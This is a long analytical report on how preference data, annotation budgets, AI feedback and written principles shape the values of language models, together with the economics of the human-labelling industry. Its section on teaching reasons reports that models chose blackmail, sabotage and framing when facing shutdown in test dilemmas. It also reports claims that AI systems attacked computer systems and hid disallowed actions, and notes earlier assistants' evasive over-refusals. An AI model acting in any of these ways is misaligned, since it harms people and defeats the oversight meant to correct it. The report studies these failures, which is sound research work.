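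The researchers drew four answers to each request independently from the same model. On average across the models, at least one of the four was traditional for only 15% of requests, and at least one was survival-oriented for 30%.

If each answer had the same chance $p$ of being traditional, the chance of finding at least one in a set of $n$ would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a set of four answers has a 15% chance of including a traditional one, each answer has about a 4% chance ($p$) of being traditional. Raising the 15% to 60% would take 23 answers, far more than an annotator could reasonably compare. The actual number would be higher, because some requests are much less likely than others to get a traditional answer.

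Developers can also raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its words more randomly. In this study, a higher temperature didn't reliably produce a wider range of values. A model can vary its wording and still give the same secular advice.

Language made more difference, with some models giving more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi. The models could therefore express other values, but rarely did so by default in English.

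### One extra instruction

To get more varied answers, Zhang and colleagues had the model write four at once instead of drawing them separately, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of requests with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction didn't mention either value.

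To test whether this helps training, the researchers made three datasets from PRISM's opening prompts. The first had answers drawn independently from Llama 3.3, the second kept PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had sets of answers that Llama 3.3 wrote with the diversity instruction. GPT-4o then labelled each dataset, playing the role of an annotator who always favoured one value, such as tradition.

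The researchers used each dataset to adapt two Llama models in four ways. One method put ten preferred answers in the prompt as examples. Another used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and the other two followed that fine-tuning with either DPO or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows how often the judge rated the adapted version of the larger model as expressing the target value better than the original did. A result of 50% means no improvement.

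| Target value and method | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Diversity instruction, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, examples in prompt | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Traditional, fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Traditional, DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Traditional, GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |
| Survival, examples in prompt | 43.3% | 52.3% | 53.0% |
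| Survival, fine-tuning | 52.2% | 60.0% | 78.4% |
| Survival, DPO | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Survival, GRPO | 57.3% | 62.2% | 88.4% |

With the ordinary answers, even a perfectly consistent annotator could barely change the model. Answers from 21 models helped only a little, since the models mostly leaned the same way. With the diversity instruction, all three training methods worked well for both values. Gains were smaller for secular-rational values, where the larger model reached only 55–64%, probably because it already leaned that way. The diverse answers did worse than PRISM's originals in only one comparison, when the smaller model had examples of survival-oriented answers in its prompt (43% versus 49%).

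The same judge labelled the data and marked the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn this judge's preferences, but not that people would like the outcome. It still shows that the choice of candidate answers can prevent a model from learning a preference. It is weaker evidence that the remedy works for other values, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

The results agree with those of Bhatia and colleagues, except that PPO barely changed their models even when the answers differed. GRPO worked about as well as DPO here, so reinforcement learning itself doesn't explain why PPO had so little effect.

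### What the remedy costs

The instruction adds a sentence or two to a prompt, and the model writes four answers with or without it. It also makes human labels better value. If each judgement costs $1 and only 15% of prompts offer a traditional answer, the developer pays about $6.67 for every judgement in which an annotator could have chosen one. If 60% of prompts offer one, the developer pays about $1.67.

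The price of annotation therefore can't explain why these answers were missing, as PRISM makes especially clear. Kirk and colleagues set out to study disagreement about values, recruited widely and connected 21 models. Adding a sentence to one model's prompt would have been less work, but they still drew the answers independently, as earlier projects had. A better explanation is habit, together with the reasonable but mistaken expectation that different models would supply different values.

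Developers may have had another reason to sample answers in the usual way. Preference data works best on answers that the model being trained would itself give, and that model would almost never give some of these deliberately varied answers. The training results suggest that this isn't a serious problem, at least for learning the two dimensions.

The remedy can also require more labels. Annotators are likely to disagree about answers that differ in values, and one label per prompt can't show how they split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, which argues for preserving disagreement in datasets, acknowledges that doing so raises costs.

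Meta paid for this when it built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include a written reason. Annotators chose among four answers, most of them written with the diversity instruction. Meta told annotators to rely on their own opinions and ignore what "the company or others might value", which is nearly the opposite of how the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia understood their job.

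Pay varied by country and education from $28 to $90 an hour, roughly two and a half to eight times PRISM's rate. Zhang and colleagues don't give a total. If each comparison took three minutes, wages alone would be about $330,000 to $1.05 million.

Even with that money, Meta couldn't get the sample it wanted. Many annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff had to check the annotators' written reasons. This probably made it harder to recruit people with less education. Meta selected 2,215 of the annotators, a group that roughly matches the five countries by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education. Checking written reasons in five languages would have cost more, so the English requirement saved money but affected whose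 values the dataset contains.

### Asking the public about the rules

A developer can also ask people which principles a model should follow, instead of inferring them from choices between answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried this in 2023 with 1,002 American adults. Participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles couldn't meet, leaving 275 statements.

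To choose among these, they sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying its approval rates in the two groups. They kept statements that scored about 0.72 or more. For example, a statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and is kept. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller group scores only 0.57 and is dropped, although about 83% of all participants agree with it.

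*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method addresses part of this objection, because the larger group can't simply outvote the smaller one. But the smaller group can only block principles, not add its own. If 95% of the smaller group and half of the larger group support a principle, it scores 0.48 and is left out. The resulting list contains principles that Americans of different views agree on, but no guidance on how to handle their disagreements.

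About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, clear answers and adapting to people with disabilities, and its principles more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well as the other model in mathematics and language. It was also more willing to answer questions with a factual basis. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused.

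OpenAI consulted a more international group about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers to cover different realistic opinions, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from GPT-4o. Meta dealt with missing answers in much the same way.

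A version of GPT-5 then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched participants' rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This figure may overstate how closely the Model Spec reflects participants' preferences. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so it might have agreed with people fairly often without the Model Spec.

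OpenAI adopted some of the changes the results suggested, postponed others and rejected some for reasons of principle or practicality. Its staff also weighed risks that participants hadn't considered, such as large-scale political manipulation. A company has good reasons to do this, but it means that OpenAI, not the participants, decided which of the public's preferences reached the rules. Money was probably a minor constraint, since 1,000 participants would cost about £14,000 at PRISM's rates, including Prolific's fee.

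In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a dataset based on the same consultation. It contains about 15,000 criteria for answering 986 prompts, some prepared in advance and some written by participants. The full version includes conflicting criteria. A shorter version keeps, for each prompt, up to four mutually compatible criteria that participants rated highly.

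One prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion tells the model to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks, and another tells it to explain the Islamic context. The short version contains neither criterion. OpenAI had already paid to collect both views, so the cost of annotation doesn't explain their omission. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

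In a test of the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The short and full versions predicted the crowd's average ranking almost equally well, at 76% and 75% of pairs. This is weak evidence that the extra criteria are unnecessary, because an average ranking already blends opposing views and so couldn't reveal much benefit from recording them separately. Both versions predicted individual choices correctly only a little over 60% of the time.

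### Whether a model should resemble the public

Two dimensions describe anyone's values only coarsely. The survival end is particularly awkward because the definition Zhang and colleagues gave their judge combines concern for economic security with low tolerance of outsiders. Someone who wants thrifty travel advice may have no hostility to foreigners, and a developer might want its model to give such advice without expressing hostility. A low share of survival-oriented answers could therefore reflect either a gap or a sensible policy. Zhang and colleagues use the dimensions only as a minimum that any broad preference dataset should capture, and they don't recommend training models towards either end.

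Preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for people. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want chatbots to seem human, despite evidence that this can be harmful. Other preferences conflict with the interests of people outside the conversation.

People also don't necessarily want a model to share their opinions. On OpinionQA, the model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's principles matched Americans' political views less well than the model trained on Anthropic's, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, as principles about impartiality would suggest. The model may therefore have scored as less representative because it was doing what the public asked for.

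The case for varied candidate answers doesn't depend on a model copying the public or changing its default behaviour. A secular reply may well be the safer first response to a grieving stranger, since an unwanted religious one could hurt. But a mourner may already have mentioned a church funeral, and a model can't learn to respond to that from a preference dataset in which no answer does.

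## Training experiments: human labels, AI feedback and written principles

Zhang and colleagues changed the answers that annotators chose between, while other researchers change who chooses and then measure the trained model. If some values are missing from preference data because human judgement is expensive, using a language model that costs under a cent per judgement should help restore them.

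### Constitutional AI

In the best-known early experiment of this kind, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels about harm. They wrote 16 principles to replace those labels. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The first stage began with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. The researchers gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer using one of the principles and rewrite it. The rewritten answer called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers repeated this process four times per prompt, drawing a principle at random each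 time. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each provoking prompt, and another language model chose between them based on one randomly drawn principle. The researchers used the probability it gave each answer as the training label, which worked much better than using only its choice. The rest of this stage followed the ordinary RLHF process.

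AI labels replaced human labels only for harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

Cost was one motive. At Lambert's 2026 prices, that many human comparisons about harm would cost at least $183,000, and the AI ones less than $1,900. Bai and colleagues also wanted to avoid collecting new labels whenever they changed the objective, and to use readable rules instead of tens of thousands of labels that nobody could summarise. They wanted a less evasive assistant too, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers and Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused controversial questions as a result.

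Crowdworkers found the new model less harmful than one trained on the human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive. But this wasn't a fair comparison of human and AI feedback, because the human labels came from the earlier project, which hadn't told workers to avoid evasive answers. For the final tests, Anthropic told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. A model trained on new human labels collected under that instruction might have done just as well.

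The price of feedback determines how easily a developer can revise the values it trains into a model. When too much training made the models preachy, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction. This seemed to help, although they judged it by reading answers rather than measuring it. With human labels, the same correction would have meant buying much of the dataset again.

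The low price of AI labelling also let a few researchers choose the principles that guided it. They described their choice as ad hoc and thought a wider group should revise the principles. Words such as "ethical" are left undefined in the principles, so the labelling model's interpretation of them shaped the data.

### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues compared the two sources at equal cost in November 2026, which Constitutional AI had not done. They used three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. They trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, then with DPO on the pairs.

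For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations in the role of randomly chosen characters, then produced two candidate answers. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged each pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. Each synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summaries, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human-labeled one.

| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic examples, helpfulness | Synthetic examples, summaries |
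|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The researchers suspect that the models learned less and less from additional examples because they all came from one small generator and one judge.

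Human data barely improved the models' helpfulness at those budgets. At $13,000, which buys about as many human examples as $100 buys synthetic ones, the best human source, HelpSteer3, overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. This suggests that human data did worse at equal cost because the same money bought far fewer examples.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's win rate reached 59% with 10,000 human examples, while its best with synthetic examples was 72%. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% with 230 examples and returned to 41% only after about 6,000.

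Human data also varies widely in quality. Models trained on SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, did worse than models with no training. The $1.30 estimate comes from a different task, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 don't change the pattern, but at Lambert's upper figure of $10 per example, the 10,000 examples would cost $100,000.

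A developer might hope to get the best of both by splitting the budget. Suppose it spends 90% of $13,000 on people. The $11,700 buys 9,000 human examples, and the remaining $1,300 buys about 127,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness, or 14 for every human example. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the money goes to people,

$$\frac{n_{\text{synthetic}}}{n_{\text{human}}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \times \frac{\text{price of a human example}}{\text{price of a synthetic example}}$$

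Banerjee and colleagues split a budget between human and synthetic examples, spending 95% to 99% of it on the human ones. Even at 99%, there were 1.3 synthetic examples for each human one. On average, the mixtures almost never beat the better of the two sources used alone.

The imbalance matters for values because training normally gives every pair the same weight. Human labels take 90% of the money but supply only 6.6% of the pairs. If all 9,000 human-labelled pairs favoured blunt answers and all the synthetic pairs favoured gentle ones, the reward model would score gentle answers 2.65 points higher, as if 93% of people preferred them. A developer who notices this can correct it by buying less synthetic data or by counting each human-labelled pair more than once.

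### What a win rate leaves out

All of these win rates come from a language model, gpt-oss-20b, which compared each trained model's answer with a reference answer. Two of the paper's authors checked it by judging 50 comparisons per task themselves. On helpfulness, its choices matched theirs 72% and 76% of the time, and the two authors agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, its choices matched theirs 78% and 66% of the time, and the authors agreed with each other 60% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that the model's judgments are similar to those of these two researchers.

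What can count as a loss depends on this judge's instructions. Its instructions for summaries are to give "no weight" to the poster's tone or voice, and to reject a long summary in favour of a short, well-formatted one. If human annotators preferred summaries that conveyed a frightened poster's fear, a model that learned this from them would get no credit for it. The instructions may also have helped synthetic data win, since models trained on it wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human data.

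For helpfulness, the judge has to give the ranking that "the majority of humans would give", so a model can score lower for having learned a minority's preference. If 80% of people prefer gentle criticism, a judge that follows this instruction marks the blunt answer down every time, even when the user belongs to the other 20%. The experiment is good evidence about the cost of producing answers that a typical reader likes, but it can't show whether the cheaper data dropped any values, because the measure ignores some values and penalises others.

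Human judges don't automatically solve this problem. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a model at Tencent on ChatGPT's preferences. Human evaluators preferred its answers to the original model's more often than not, yet the share of answers they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points, or 11 answers on a test of 240 prompts. The head-to-head comparisons didn't reveal that correctness had declined while style improved.

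ChatGPT's labels matched human judgement on 78% of open questions but only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where ChatGPT tended to favour detailed and attractive answers over correct ones. Li and colleagues had it check final answers against known solutions, which raised its accuracy on both types to at least 80%. A model trained on the improved labels satisfied evaluators slightly more often than the original did. The check added only about 10% to the cost of the AI labels, but it works only for questions with an answer key.

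### Sending only the hard cases to people

Human judgement looks more valuable in the Skywork experiments than in Banerjee and colleagues' results. Using an early version of their collection, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked public pairs to the training data, and the reward model did no better than the original. In a smaller test, filtering the new pairs with language models raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points more than machine filtering alone.

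The two results are compatible because Banerjee and colleagues started with base models that had almost everything to learn about being an assistant, while Liu and colleagues started with a reward model that had already learned from carefully chosen data. Cheap labels may be enough for early training, with people needed for later refinements. However, the Skywork benchmarks mostly reward correctness and broadly shared preferences, so they provide little evidence about disputed values.

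This suggests paying people only where the machine is likely to be wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a method for finding those cases. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from its labels. For each pair, the researchers then calculate

$$\Delta = r(\text{answer GPT-4o chose}) - r(\text{answer GPT-4o rejected})$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the label fits the general pattern in the data, so the researchers keep it. A strongly negative $\Delta$ means the label conflicts with the pattern, so they reverse it without human review. People label some of the pairs in between, starting with those whose $\Delta$ is closest to that of the reversed pairs. The researchers retrain the reward model over several rounds, typically counting each human label four times.

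When people labelled 6% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the reward model's agreement with human choices rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. On the Reddit summaries, labelling 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated language models trained on the resulting labels slightly higher than models trained on fully human-labelled data. At Lambert's lowest prices, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $7,000 instead of $100,000.

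The savings depend on the model being uncertain where human judgment is needed. A language model may be uncertain about two nearly identical summaries, yet confidently prefer the answer that tells a daughter to put her career before her parents' wishes. Even if many people would choose the other answer, they won't be asked, because the model's label is confident. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample of the confident labels, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and the check looks for low overall agreement. If 80% of people agree with the model, the labels will pass the check and the views of the other 20% will be lost.

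The method can also reverse correct labels for exceptions to a general preference. Suppose GPT-4o usually prefers secular replies to grieving users but correctly prefers a religious one when the user mentions a church funeral. If the reward model learns only the general preference, it would give the religious reply a much lower score, and the method would reverse the label. Liu and colleagues also reversed labels on discarded pairs, which raised their largest reward model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels corrects mistakes, but it also treats sincere minority preferences as mistakes.

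Routing also can't capture a value that appears in neither answer, and one human label on a hard case can't show how people divide over it. A random sample with several labels per pair would reveal more of this disagreement, but it would look inefficient when measured, as is usual, by accuracy gained per human label. On HH-RLHF, Xu and colleagues gained almost 16 times as much accuracy per label by targeting likely errors as by choosing pairs at random. Still, at $1 per opinion, collecting ten opinions on each of 500 randomly chosen questions about values would cost $5,000, or 1% of a $500,000 contract.

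None of these experiments varied who gave the human labels. The closest evidence is the experiment with Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers, which didn't involve ordinary preference data.

### Values the model already has

The source of the labels may matter less than expected if the model already favors certain values. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, using established word lists for agency (such as "success" and "skills") and communion (such as "love" and "friends"). They asked for the greatest thing ever in many wordings. On average, the ten words that the Gemma-based models scored highest included five about communion and none about agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 and 2.3. The base models showed the same difference in their word probabilities before any preference training.

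The researchers also tracked the difference while training a Gemma and a Llama reward model on the same 77,000 Skywork pairs, going through the data twice. It narrowed at first, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through, and never closed. Repeating the same labels therefore seems a poor substitute for buying more. More labels may not be enough either, because two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings. Most of this evidence concerns one-word answers, though earlier tests with longer ones pointed the same way.

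A model's existing leanings also affect the last step of RLHF. With a penalty of weight $w$ for straying from the starting model, the ideal trained model gives answer $y$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{trained}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/w}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a grieving user a religious reply 4% of the time and a secular one otherwise, and 80% of annotators prefer the religious reply. The reward model then scores the religious reply $\ln 4$ higher, which multiplies its odds by four when the weight $w$ is 1. The trained model still gives that reply only 14% of the time. Lowering $w$ would raise that share without any new annotation.

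AI feedback adds another possible source of inherited values, because the labelling model has its own pretraining. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma. Banerjee and colleagues used a Qwen model as their labeller, which might favour warm answers because of its pretraining, although neither team tested this. Buying human labels instead removes the labelling model's leanings but not those of the reward model or the starting model.

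### Teaching the reasons

If labels alone can't easily overcome what a model learned in pretraining, a developer can try explaining the behavior it wants. Anthropic tested this after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failures mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chats without software tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI characters in stories.

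The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Size in tokens | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
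| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped only a little, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. Adding reasons to the examples helped far more. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, although in them a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice.

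This is the strongest evidence so far that reasons contain information that a record of choices leaves out. Annotators might take three times as long per comparison if they had to write reasons, but here Claude wrote them. It drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%, barely better than with no training. So most of the benefit came from the constitution, which people wrote once and Claude applied to thousands of cases without anyone being paid to judge each one.

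Existing preference data was a poor substitute. When Kutasov and colleagues used Anthropic's reward model to select the training examples, the result was even worse than the 15% they got by removing examples of bad behaviour. They think the reward model was a poor guide to what was appropriate in such situations.

Training Claude on dilemmas similar to those in this test improved its test result but not its scores on a broader automated audit. Training on the advice examples gave the best overall audit score. In another experiment, training a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories targeted blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

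Hardly anyone would defend blackmail, sabotage or framing a colleague, so the experiments don't test how well this approach handles values that people dispute. A document can explain why frank criticism is respectful or why gentle criticism is. Teaching either explanation could cost the same, and Anthropic decides which one to include. Huang and colleagues showed that a developer can instead train a model on principles from the public, but their selection method kept only principles with broad support.

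It is also unclear how far principles carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Kutasov and colleagues' results are partly consistent with this account, since several of the many datasets they tried barely worked. Even after training on the constitution, their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

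A model that follows a principle in its advice but not in its actions hasn't yet learned it as a value, because it doesn't apply the principle consistently. Finding such gaps requires testing the model in many unfamiliar situations, and cheap AI-written training data doesn't reduce the cost of that testing.

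## Industry records: which tasks get paid human judgement

Machine labels cost about a hundredth as much as human ones, but AI companies are still buying more human judgement. Mercor, a vendor that pays its experts more than $85 an hour on average, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That was 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the $614 million came from companies that build large general-purpose models, and Mercor's biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

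Revenue figures, job advertisements and companies' reports of their own mistakes give some idea of what these buyers want. None separates spending on a model's skills from spending on its values, so outsiders have to infer the split from the kinds of work offered.

### Human data against computing

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (2025), Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing that trained the leading models of 2024. They compared the estimated combined revenue of major labelling vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported cost of the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

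Vendor revenue is a rough proxy for what these models' developers spent on labels, because it includes sales to other customers and leaves out annotators whom developers hire directly. The computing total is a bigger problem because it leaves out experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final runs. If the same 10% share held for the other developers, labels would have cost about 0.31 times as much as their research computing, not 3.1 times.

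Zhu and Kang's growth figure looks even weaker. They report that labelling costs rose 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and acknowledge that Mercor, which grew very fast from a tiny base, accounts for most of the increase. But Scale AI alone took in about $870 million in 2024. If the total had risen 88-fold, the whole market would have been worth only tens of millions of dollars in 2023, which is hard to believe.

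One case study shows how the price of a label can determine whether human data costs more than computing. Training the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 took about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 examples. At an assumed $100 per example, human-made data would have cost about $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. At $1 per example, the price of a simple comparison, it would have cost about $140,000, less than a third of the cost of the computing.

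By 2026 the leading companies were spending far more on computing than on annotation. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. Mercor's revenue from all its customers had reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. That is about 5% of Anthropic's spending, which probably also covers running models for customers. The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

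These sums weaken the case that leading companies can't afford to ask people about values. Ten human opinions on each of 500 value-laden questions, at $1 apiece, would cost $5,000, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in about four seconds. A university group might lack the money, but a company of that size that went without those opinions would be choosing to spend the money on something else.

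### Professionals who write the tests

Spending on annotation increasingly goes to professionals. The fullest account of their work is 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Software was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. AI companies therefore set out to build similar tests for other work, and have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good result looks like.

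Some of these workers write rubrics, and others grade them. Some write an ideal answer or explain each step that led them to it. Others write "stumpers", requests that the current model can't handle. In one kind of project, a team of professionals plays the staff of an invented company and produces a hundred or more files, which a second team uses to set problems for a model.

Vendors recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers, but also chefs, archivists, police sergeants, teachers and wildlife conservation scientists. One advertisement was for an expert in the humour of North American teenagers who could explain it clearly and logically. Demand therefore extends beyond subjects with right answers, but buyers want even judgements about humour in a form that someone can check.

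Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that "labs want models that do economically valuable work". He adds that professional work depends on knowing how a task gets done and how a particular company does it, including its policies and standards of quality. The second kind of knowledge contains the employer's values. If a bank commissioned a rubric for letters to customers who have missed a payment, the rubric would record how the bank wants to treat those customers, who wouldn't be in the annotator pool.

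OpenAI still pays people for general rating of chats, according to a 404 Media investigation summarised in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026).

### High rates and unstable work

Some contractors earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports rates as high as $1,000. Average earnings are much lower. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. That is about $133 each a day, or roughly an hour and a half of work at $85 an hour.

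*The AI Training Rate Card*, published by AITraining.jobs, collects pay rates from vendors' public listings. The figures below are the median hourly rates that two platforms advertised in late 2026, one near each end of the range. What workers actually earn may differ from these advertised rates.

| Field | Higher advertised median | Lower advertised median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
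| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of these gaps arise because platforms hire in different countries. For roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate for red-teaming and AI safety work was $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. Buyers will evidently pay well for some judgements about harm. But red-teamers mostly look for cases where a model breaks existing rules, and the rate does not show how many hours of this work the vendors buy.

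Even well-paid projects can end without warning. A worker whom Dzieza calls Katya liked her first Mercor project, which involved writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Managers paused it two days after she started and then cancelled it. A later, nearly identical project paid $8 an hour less and also required her to write questions the model couldn't answer, with no extra time. Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed at Mercor said that demands rose while pay fell and time limits got shorter.

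Time pressure can change the data. One retail expert's time allowance fell from eight hours a task to five, then three and a half. She switched off the company's monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to make her request harder for them. The customer was paying for an expert's judgement of what is difficult in retail, but some of what it received came from chatbots. Another worker stopped his timer whenever he ran over the limit and finished the task unpaid. This keeps the quality up but makes the time limit look reasonable to the people who set it.

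### How an automatic check trains a model

The experts' work feeds into a kind of training that Barber and Denain describe for Epoch AI, drawing on interviews and messages from 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers. Each task consists of a prompt, such as a request to repair a program, and a grader, such as a set of unit tests. The model tries the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

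GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments on varied answers, compares each attempt with the others on the same task. If attempt $i$ scores $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average score of the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Suppose two attempts out of eight pass, scoring 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training reinforces the successes and discourages the failures. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is nothing to learn, which is why buyers want tasks that the model solves occasionally.

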